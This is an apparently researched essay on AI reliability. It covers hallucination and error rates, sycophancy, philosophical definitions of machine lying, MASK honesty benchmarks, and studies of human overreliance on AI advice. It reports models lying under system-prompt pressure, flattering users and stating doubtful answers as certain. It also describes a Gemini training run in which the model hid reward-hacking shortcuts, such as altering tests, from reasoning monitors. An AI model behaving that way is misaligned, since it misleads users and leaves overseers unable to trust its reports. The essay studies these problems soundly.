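Developers can also encourage models to admit uncertainty without waiting for the benchmarks to change. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions on a multilingual factual test and was wrong on only 12.1%. But if the remaining answers were all correct, about 27% of the answers it did commit to were wrong, and that is the error rate that matters to a user who sees only those answers.

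Web search reduces hallucination, but as Kalai and colleagues point out, models still have an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. The chatbots in the news study could search the web, and they declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. A plausible cause is training that rewards the answers people prefer. If people give higher ratings to answers that repeat their mistaken beliefs, training makes the model more likely to repeat them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

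The EBU and BBC's guide for developers, a companion to their study, rightly lists sycophancy under excessive sensitivity to the wording of a question. Suppose the woman asks, "It's fine to take this with my flu remedy, isn't it?" and the chatbot agrees. If it would also have agreed with "I shouldn't take this with my flu remedy, should I?", its agreement gives her no information about whether the combination is safe.

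A chatbot may select information that supports what a user already leans toward, so the user becomes more confident without learning much. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University makes this point about voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University says he gives his chatbots a standing instruction to tell him what is true and not what he wants to hear, and that this changes how they respond.

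Newer models are probably better in this respect. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Questions that contain a false assumption are a related test, since the agreeable response is to accept the assumption. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of such assumptions, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so even the stronger model did not reject one in five.

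### How often chatbots are wrong

Published error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an error. The figures below come from the two studies already mentioned, on election and news questions, and from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for a model it released in September 2026.

| Questions | What counted as an error | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to vote, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% | NPR |
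| How to vote, October 2026 | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% | NPR |
| All election questions, October 2026 | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% | NPR |
| News, May and June 2025 | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% | EBU and BBC |
| News, May and June 2025 | Significant problem of any kind | 45% | EBU and BBC |
| OpenAI's internal benchmark, September 2026 | "Hallucination", with no definition | 4.2% | OpenAI |

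The election figures come from an ongoing study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which puts real voters' questions to seven chatbots. The 5.9% are the errors that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one that NPR saw, Claude was asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district and gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so anyone who relied on them might have registered too late.

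Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. All three are machines, so the fact that an answer comes from a machine is no reason to prefer the most accurate one. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its interface for programmers. The researchers said they got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

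The journalists in the news study found significant problems in 45% of answers. This widely quoted figure is not the share of answers that were false, because the journalists also marked answers down for poor sourcing, missing context, and mixing opinion with fact. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included true claims that the cited page didn't support. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, twice as many as any other chatbot, mostly because of its sourcing. The four chatbots had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

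These results are also old, since the journalists used the free chatbots available in mid-2025. Chatbots were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The differences between questions are more likely to have lasted. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed judgements, and best on simple, stable facts.

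OpenAI's 4.2% is the lowest rate in the table and the hardest to interpret. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2% on the same benchmark, so Astra improved greatly on whatever the benchmark measures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the published rate for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card has hardly any details of the test and omits even the number of questions.

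OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports testing the model on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI counts how many of the new model's responses contain any error, and how many repeat the error that the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to produce hallucinations, and warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

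An error rate also depends on whether the test counts claims or whole answers. Aigazine, a technology news site, reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. Both figures can be right. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being false, independently of the rest, a response with seven claims has a 5.5% chance of containing at least one false one. Longer answers therefore tend to contain more errors, even when each claim is equally reliable.

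The newest model is not always the most accurate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the earlier and more expensive Claude Fable 5.

### Why a false answer reads like a true one

When people guess, they often hesitate, say "I think", or give a vague answer like "some time in the autumn". A precise answer usually means the speaker looked it up or remembers it.

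A language model composes true and false answers in the same way, so a precise date is no harder for it to produce than a vague one. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title, year and university. All the titles and years were wrong, and only ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon. Each title was plausible for a machine learning dissertation, so someone who asked only one of the chatbots would have found nothing suspicious in the answer.

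The layout of an answer can make this worse. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave the BBC a section headed "Key Quotes". One quotation reworded what a union leader had said, and the BBC could find no trace of another, supposedly from a council spokesperson. Quotation marks and a heading normally suggest that somebody copied the words from a record. The Georgian broadcaster GPB, which also took part in the study, called the general effect a "dangerous illusion of reliability".

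This would matter less if a model's expressed confidence were well calibrated, but some evidence suggests that calibration gets worse during training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the probabilities the model gave to the options matched how often those options were correct. After reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers, the match was noticeably worse.

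The early success makes sense because the model's score in the first stage depends on the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model were consistently overconfident, lowering all its high probabilities would improve the score, so training tends to remove the bias. Later training scores the answer itself, and a confident correct answer may be rewarded as much as a hesitant one, or more. GPT-4 is now very old, but the same pressures can affect its successors.

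Current models do better when asked for a number, and the best models in ConfidenceBench gave fairly useful probabilities. But the tone of a model's ordinary prose may not match the estimate it would have given if asked.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A lack of knowledge can't fully explain those cases. If Anthropic's description is right, something in the model registered the doubt, but the model didn't tell the user. That is a problem for step 3 of the argument as well as step 4, because a source that presents an answer as certain while doubting it is not obviously sincere.

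## Whether AI systems can lie

Whether Claude Opus 5 was lying when it stated a doubtful answer as certain depends on what counts as a lie. Under the most widely accepted definition, a person lies when they make a statement they believe is false and intend the person they are addressing to believe it.

### What a lie requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists four conditions for lying. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it.

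A lie doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is with his cousins, but by chance the guards find him in the cemetery. Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. Someone who says something false by honest mistake is not lying.

People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Saying nothing isn't lying on this definition either, even if the silence misleads someone.

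Lying requires someone to lie to, and a chatbot clearly has that when it tells the woman with toothache that she can take 4,000 milligrams. The other conditions are harder for a language model to meet. On one common account, even making a statement requires intending the hearer to recognise how one is using the words. Believing the statement false and intending the hearer to accept it seem even more obviously to require a mind. So most of the dispute is about whether a language model has beliefs and intentions, or anything close enough to them.

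### The case that models have no beliefs

If models have no beliefs or intentions, they can't lie. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) describes two well-known ways to explain their behavior without beliefs or intentions. One is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which repeats patterns from its training text. The other is that it plays a character and any beliefs belong to that character, much as an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" doesn't believe he is.

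Models are also inconsistent in ways that are hard to reconcile with having beliefs. If a chatbot agrees with whatever a user suggests about her flu remedy, it's hard to say what it believes about the remedy.

The linguist Mark Liberman raised a related doubt in Language Log's *AI deception?*, after a 2024 news article said that AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose". For decades people have written programs to play poker and bridge, which involve bluffing, but nobody attributed human intentions to those programs in the same way. Liberman didn't think this proved the newer claims wrong, but it does show that behaviour that looks like deceit is not enough to establish a deceiver's state of mind.

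On the other side, some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to explain and predict what it does. A commenter on Liberman's post mentions Daniel Dennett, who was willing to say that a chess computer wants to get its queen out early. By that standard, chatbots probably have beliefs, since a long conversation with one is very difficult to describe in any other terms. But the standard is generous, and many people would say it shows only that it's convenient to talk as if these systems have beliefs.

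Evidence also comes from inside the models. Researchers feed a model true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a second, simpler program called a *probe* to tell from that activity which statements were true. Thormann cites several studies in which this worked. A probe's success shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it. Critics therefore won't call these internal states beliefs unless they are accurate, consistent with one another, similar across subjects, and involved in producing the model's answers. How far current models meet those criteria is still disputed.

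### Indifference to truth

A different view is that models produce *bullshit*, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without concern for whether they are true. A liar has to care about the truth enough to steer someone away from it, whereas a bullshitter may not know the truth and just wants to seem knowledgeable. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). Frankfurt's bullshitter has an aim, which a chatbot may lack, so they distinguished "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which isn't. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

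Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, defends the same view and argues that a hearer may be able to infer the truth from a lie because the lie has some connection to it, while bullshit has none. He imagines a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac and always says he slept less than he did. If the friend claims three hours, someone who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and picks three because it sounds low, that person can't infer anything about how long he slept.

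Landes thinks people can still learn from bullshit about things they can examine for themselves. In his example, a bored gallery visitor makes up a remark about the village in the background of Monet's *Haystacks*. His companion looks at the painting and sees that the remark is right. She now has her own reason to believe it, even though he made it up. The woman with toothache can check a chatbot's answer in the same way if she has the packet in front of her.

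The argument is weakest where it infers that a system indifferent to the truth has no connection with it. An accurate bathroom scale is indifferent to what anyone weighs, but its readings are excellent evidence because its makers built the display to depend on weight. Developers likewise train models partly by rewarding correct answers. If a chatbot gets 98 of 100 dosage questions right, its answers are connected to the truth whether or not it cares about being right. Landes is right that a model selects each word from a set of probabilities, but that doesn't settle what the probabilities depend on.

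The bullshit view also gives no reason to trust machines, even if they don't lie, since Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies.

### Deception without a human mind

Some philosophers avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds by defining deception through its effects. Christian Tarsney proposed in 2025 that a statement is deceptive if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs on some question further from what she would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The unqualified answer "4,000 milligrams" could be deceptive in this sense if it leads a woman who weighs 47 kg to think eight tablets are safe for her, even though the figure is right for most adults and nobody meant to harm her.

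In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) argues that a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. He counts something as a system's goal if attributing it to the system is useful for explaining its behaviour, so a poker program has the goal of winning chips and can probably deceive. He then distinguishes five ways in which systems that can deceive differ, including how skilfully they deceive, how inclined they are to do it, and how much they register about their situation.

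Thormann objects that definitions like these don't reliably separate deception from error. The problem is clearer with Tarsney's definition, because an innocent hallucination about someone's birthday also moves people away from the truth. This is a serious fault in a theory of deception but a much smaller one in a warning to users, who would be misled either way.

Thormann's own proposal uses simplified versions of belief and desire, called *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*, which are internal states that combine to produce behaviour. A thermostat has both in a minimal way. If it registers 17 degrees and its target is 20, it turns on the heating. With a target of 15, it would leave the heating off at the same reading. A table has neither, because nothing about it can vary in this way.

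An extended abstract of the same paper, under the name Tom-Felix Berger, gives the resulting definition. A system strategically deceives someone if three things hold:

1. Its behaviour causes the person to believe something false, or keeps them from believing the truth.
2. It has a g-belief that the thing is false.
3. It behaves this way because it has a g-desire for the person to be misled and a g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

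A thermostat fails this test for lying because its states are only about temperature. A language model could pass without having anything like human consciousness. But even a thermostat has g-beliefs, so finding them in a language model proves very little. A researcher needs to find a state about *what the user believes*, and evidence that this state helps cause the false statement.

Thormann points out that a model trained to please its users might acquire a false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant, because that g-belief would be useful in training. Under the proposal, its praise would then be sincere in the simplified sense but worthless as an assessment.

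### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false answer looks the same on the screen whether it is a lie or an error. Researchers therefore compare it with what the same model answers when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define two rates for questions to which the model knows the answer:

hallucination rate = 1 − P(true answer)

lying rate = 1 − P(true answer, given an incentive or instruction to lie)

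Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 98% of the time when someone simply asks, but only 5% of the time when it has a reason to say something else. Its hallucination rate is 2% and its lying rate is 95%, so few of its false answers come from ignorance.

Huan and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings they could inspect and alter. They chose questions that it rarely got wrong by mistake but almost always answered falsely when told to lie. They then switched off some of its *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. With 12 of the 1,024 heads switched off, it answered falsely only about as often as it made ordinary mistakes. They also asked for made-up answers about who Jeff Bezos is. The unaltered model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched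 off it described the founder of Amazon.

This counts against the idea that models are equally indifferent to everything they output. The model had the correct answer available, and producing the false one took extra machinery that the researchers could disable. They also found that the model's internal states were generally closer to those during true answers when it hallucinated than when it lied.

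Most of these answers would still not be lies on the traditional definition, because someone who asks for a false answer and gets one hasn't been deceived. The study's sales experiment comes closer to lying. Huan and colleagues had a model try to sell a product with known strengths and weaknesses to a simulated buyer over three rounds of conversation, which gave it an incentive to mislead. When the researchers altered the model's internal states to make it more honest, it generally sold less. Human salespeople face the same trade-off, but the model faced it without needing any desire for money. However, the buyer was also a program, and the encyclopedia's definition requires the speaker to believe the addressee is a person.

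### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same comparison on a larger scale. Suppose a chatbot's instructions state that it works for the maker of a cold remedy and must protect sales. A customer asks whether the remedy contains paracetamol, and the chatbot says no. If the same model consistently says yes when asked without those instructions, MASK counts the first reply as a lie.

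The benchmark has 1,500 human-written test cases, each with a simple factual claim, a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. The researchers ask the model the main neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise they treat its steady answer as its belief and compare it with what it stated under pressure. A second language model extracts the claims from the answers. The two methods agreed on 86.4% of the 150 cases that the researchers also labelled by hand, so the results could be off by several points.

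"Belief" here just means a stable answer in neutral conditions. A sceptic about machine minds can accept the measurements and reject the word.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, xAI's Grok 2 had the highest, at 63.0%, followed by lower rates of 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of the ten. No model in their main comparison openly stuck to its belief in more than 46% of cases, because models also often gave evasive answers.

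They also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean exactly the same order) but to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). This matters for the modest version of the argument from machine status because a system can become more competent without becoming more honest, so evidence of its competence is poor evidence of its honesty.

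The best models score much higher in the newest results. Scale Labs' public *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 cases that developers haven't seen and reports an honesty score, which is 100 minus the percentage of lies. Scores range from about 42 to 96.3. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 when it writes out its reasoning first, while GPT-4o scores 60.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 49.1. Reasoning seems to help some models and not others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises from 72.3 to 82.1 with reasoning, but OpenAI's o3-mini does no better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest.

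A model can score 96 while telling the truth less than 96% of the time, because evasive answers count as honest, and so do cases where the model has no stable belief. According to Scale Labs, these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. If the figure for the top model is 30%, that model plainly stated its belief in about 66% of cases. The leaderboard is also a poor guide to current systems, since most of its models date from 2025 or earlier. Its top score has barely changed from the 96.1 that Scale AI's *MASK* (2025) reported in September of that year.

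The lie rates in MASK also don't show how often chatbots lie in ordinary use, because the people who wrote the cases tried them out on seven existing models to find prompts that would draw out falsehoods. In some cases the user openly asks for disinformation. That user is closer to an accomplice, and the people who might be deceived are those who read the text later. MASK does establish that models that give the right answer in one setting will often give a wrong one in another, when the only relevant change is that a falsehood has become useful.

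### What models leave out

A source can also mislead by leaving something out. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns the reward in training without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model might alter a test so that faulty code passes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model was penalised for mentioning them. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's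 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google says it avoids training models against its monitors for this reason.

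None of those silent shortcuts was a lie on the traditional definition, because the model made no statement about them. They may not have involved any intention either, since training penalized mentions of the shortcuts and so made those mentions rarer. But anyone who read the reasoning to find out what the model had done would have been misled, and more so at the end of the run than at the beginning.

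An omission can mislead an ordinary user in the same way. Suppose someone asks a model for a report, and a file needed for the report is missing. If the report looks finished, the user will wrongly assume it is complete, whether the model concealed the missing file or just didn't mention it.

### Falsehoods that makers build in

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

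This can be explained without a theory of machine minds, because the motives belonged to the people who commissioned the software, not to the software itself. In the strict sense the car didn't lie, since its performance in the test wasn't a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about wearing a wig. The company did lie to regulators, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included importing cars by means of false statements.

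Unlike a car, a chatbot produces statements, so its makers can lie through it more directly. The encyclopedia allows for lies told through something that isn't a person, such as when someone types false answers into a bank's cash machine. Likewise, a company is lying to its customers if it instructs its chatbot to tell them that a remedy contains no paracetamol, knowing that it does.

The company that deploys a chatbot usually gives it a *system prompt*, standing instructions that users normally don't see. In 27% of the cases on Scale Labs' leaderboard, the system prompt gives the model the facts but encourages it to give the user a false account. These cases test whether the model will go along with a dishonest company. A model that refuses gives the user some protection, which Volkswagen's software could not have given regulators. But that protection comes from how the developer trained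 the model, so users can't assume they have it just because they are dealing with a machine.

### The version that survives

The claim that machines cannot lie may well be true in one sense. If lying requires beliefs and intentions like a person's, and language models have neither, then nothing they state is a lie. But this is no reason to trust their statements, because a source without beliefs can't be sincere either.

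Which step of the argument from machine status fails depends on how "lie" is defined. In the strict sense, a sales chatbot that states a falsehood to close a deal hasn't lied, so step 4, that what a source says is true if the source does not lie, would require the customer to believe the falsehood. In a looser sense, a model lies whenever it gives a false answer under pressure after giving the right one in neutral conditions. Step 3, that an AI system does not lie, is then false of the models that did this in the MASK tests. The argument seems convincing only if "lie" means different things in the two steps.

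The woman with toothache can know her risk without settling whether a chatbot can lie. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 98 of 100 questions about ingredients correctly in a neutral test, but only 70 of 100 when its system prompt favours the pharmacy's own brand. If she asks it about that brand, she has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer. That chance is the same whether the chatbot intends to deceive her, is indifferent to the truth, or has no inner life.

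The difference between lies and mistakes still matters to her in one respect, because they tend to occur in different places. Mistakes are most likely where the system lacks information, such as on an obscure drug or a recent change in the guidance. Falsehoods that serve someone's purpose can occur even on the simplest questions, including ones the system answers correctly elsewhere, so she would learn little about the pharmacy's chatbot from a good score on a neutral test. She would learn more from knowing who wrote its instructions and what they sell.

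## What people do when an AI gives them a wrong answer

A pharmacy chatbot that is wrong about its own brand 30% of the time can harm only the customers who act on its answers. A customer who could spot the wrong answers would lose only time. To test whether people can spot them, researchers give people a mix of right and wrong advice and count how often they follow each kind.

Suppose a customer follows 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. She shows little *underreliance*, which is rejecting an output that is right, but a lot of *overreliance*, which is accepting an output that is wrong. A customer who follows 30% of both is more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Either rate by itself mostly reflects how willing a person is to take advice. The gap between the two rates shows discernment, because someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will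 follow both equally often.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample. Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking an answer like this takes a few seconds, so participants didn't have to trust the AI assistant's answers.

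The first experiment had 359 participants. A third of them worked alone. The others had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. The researchers had secretly instructed it how to answer. It gave the right answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

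People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone, and those who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

If the two kinds of puzzle were equally common, people with the assistant solved about 51% overall, about 5 points more than people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. But their confidence rose by nearly 12 points, so they also became more overconfident.

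The figure of 79.8% probably exaggerates the assistant's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents and asked ChatGPT to confirm it would count as having followed the assistant. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

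In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. The table gives the two rates for puzzles on which participants consulted the assistant.

| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap in points |
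|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Under time pressure, participants followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the change in the gap between the two was small enough to be due to chance. The time limit also made people worse at solving puzzles alone, and a good assistant was very useful under that limit. Participants who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the timed puzzles on which it was right. By comparison, people with unlimited time had a 46.9% success rate on a puzzle that everyone had to do alone.

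Financial reward and feedback together improved discernment far more than anything else. Participants became more willing to follow right answers and much less willing to follow wrong ones. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles the assistant got wrong, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they did alone. The same people got both the reward and the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether one or both helped.

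Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback separately. Their participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and answered again. In the early conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. With feedback after each conversation, people sided with the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had learned nothing useful about whether to believe their adviser.

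Feedback taught people about the adviser but didn't make them better at judging its arguments. In the first experiment, which included feedback, the adviser always disagreed with the participant on the last question. It persuaded 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. Participants also couldn't tell why an adviser kept being wrong. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them, though the researchers had in fact given it those instructions.

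### Surrender, delegation and automation bias

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less and were more accurate when it was wrong. In the second experiment, only trust predicted who followed the assistant, but all three traits were related to resisting wrong answers in the pooled data. However, Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so participants' experience with the assistant may have affected the trust they reported. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a separate study, on telling real faces from synthetic ones, which also suggests that AI more easily misleads people who view it positively.

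Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person delegates a particular task but still does the reasoning. The woman with toothache is offloading if she reads both packets and has a chatbot add up the paracetamol, but she is surrendering if she asks it whether she can take the two remedies together and accepts a yes without question.

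An older idea is *automation bias*, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of finding and weighing information themselves. Shaw and Nave credit it to a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automated aids such as those in aircraft cockpits. It can lead a pilot to shut down a healthy engine because a warning light indicates a fire, even though the other instruments look normal (an error of commission), or to miss a real fire because no light came on (an error of omission).

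Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias refers to specific errors like these, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. By their definition, someone can surrender to a correct answer and make no error. The distinction is real, but their experiments can't directly measure whether anyone stopped thinking. When participants consulted an assistant that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and overruling it and getting the puzzle right as offloading (19.7%). A participant who worked carefully through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that ChatGPT agreed would count as surrendering. The results are therefore strong evidence that participants relied too much on the assistant, but weaker evidence about the thinking behind that reliance.

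### Giving an answer instead of admitting ignorance

On many questions a person can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments in which 3,132 participants could do this. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that text on the internet rarely mentions, so their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

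In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The later experiments also measured accuracy. With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

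In other conditions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. When the researchers repeated these rules before every question, people without AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost about half a cent per question on average. People with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question.

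The money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI less often, and those with access to it got more answers right than when no money was at stake. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results, and people again rarely declined.

People who accepted the AI's advice in these experiments may have been delegating sensibly, even though the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule this out, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone who has found chatbots good at film questions has some reason to expect another good answer, and newer models often got most of these questions right. The experiments are good evidence of how far people will follow a bad source, but they don't establish that following it was foolish.

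### Disagreeing with people who have already answered

People may follow an AI less readily if they answer first. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants answer first in a simulation of drone warfare at the University of California, Merced. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to choose from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but participants didn't know this.

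The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants often reversed their choices when it disagreed with them. They did so in 58.3% of disagreements in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67.3% in the second, with 423 people online. These are percentages of disagreements, not of people. When the robot agreed, participants almost never reversed. Accuracy fell when the robot disagreed, from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

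The task was designed to leave people unsure, and their initial confidence averaged only about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been considerably more confident than those who changed it. People who considered the robot intelligent were also more likely to change their answer, so they seem to have been responding to its apparent competence and not just avoiding an argument.

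In other studies, people changed their answers much less often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People who had answered wrongly adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, and people who had answered correctly gave up their answer 20% of the time when the AI was wrong. The 14-point gap is close to the 12.9 points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but both rates are far lower. The comparison is rough because Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, and much of the advice came from simple classifiers that offered no explanation.

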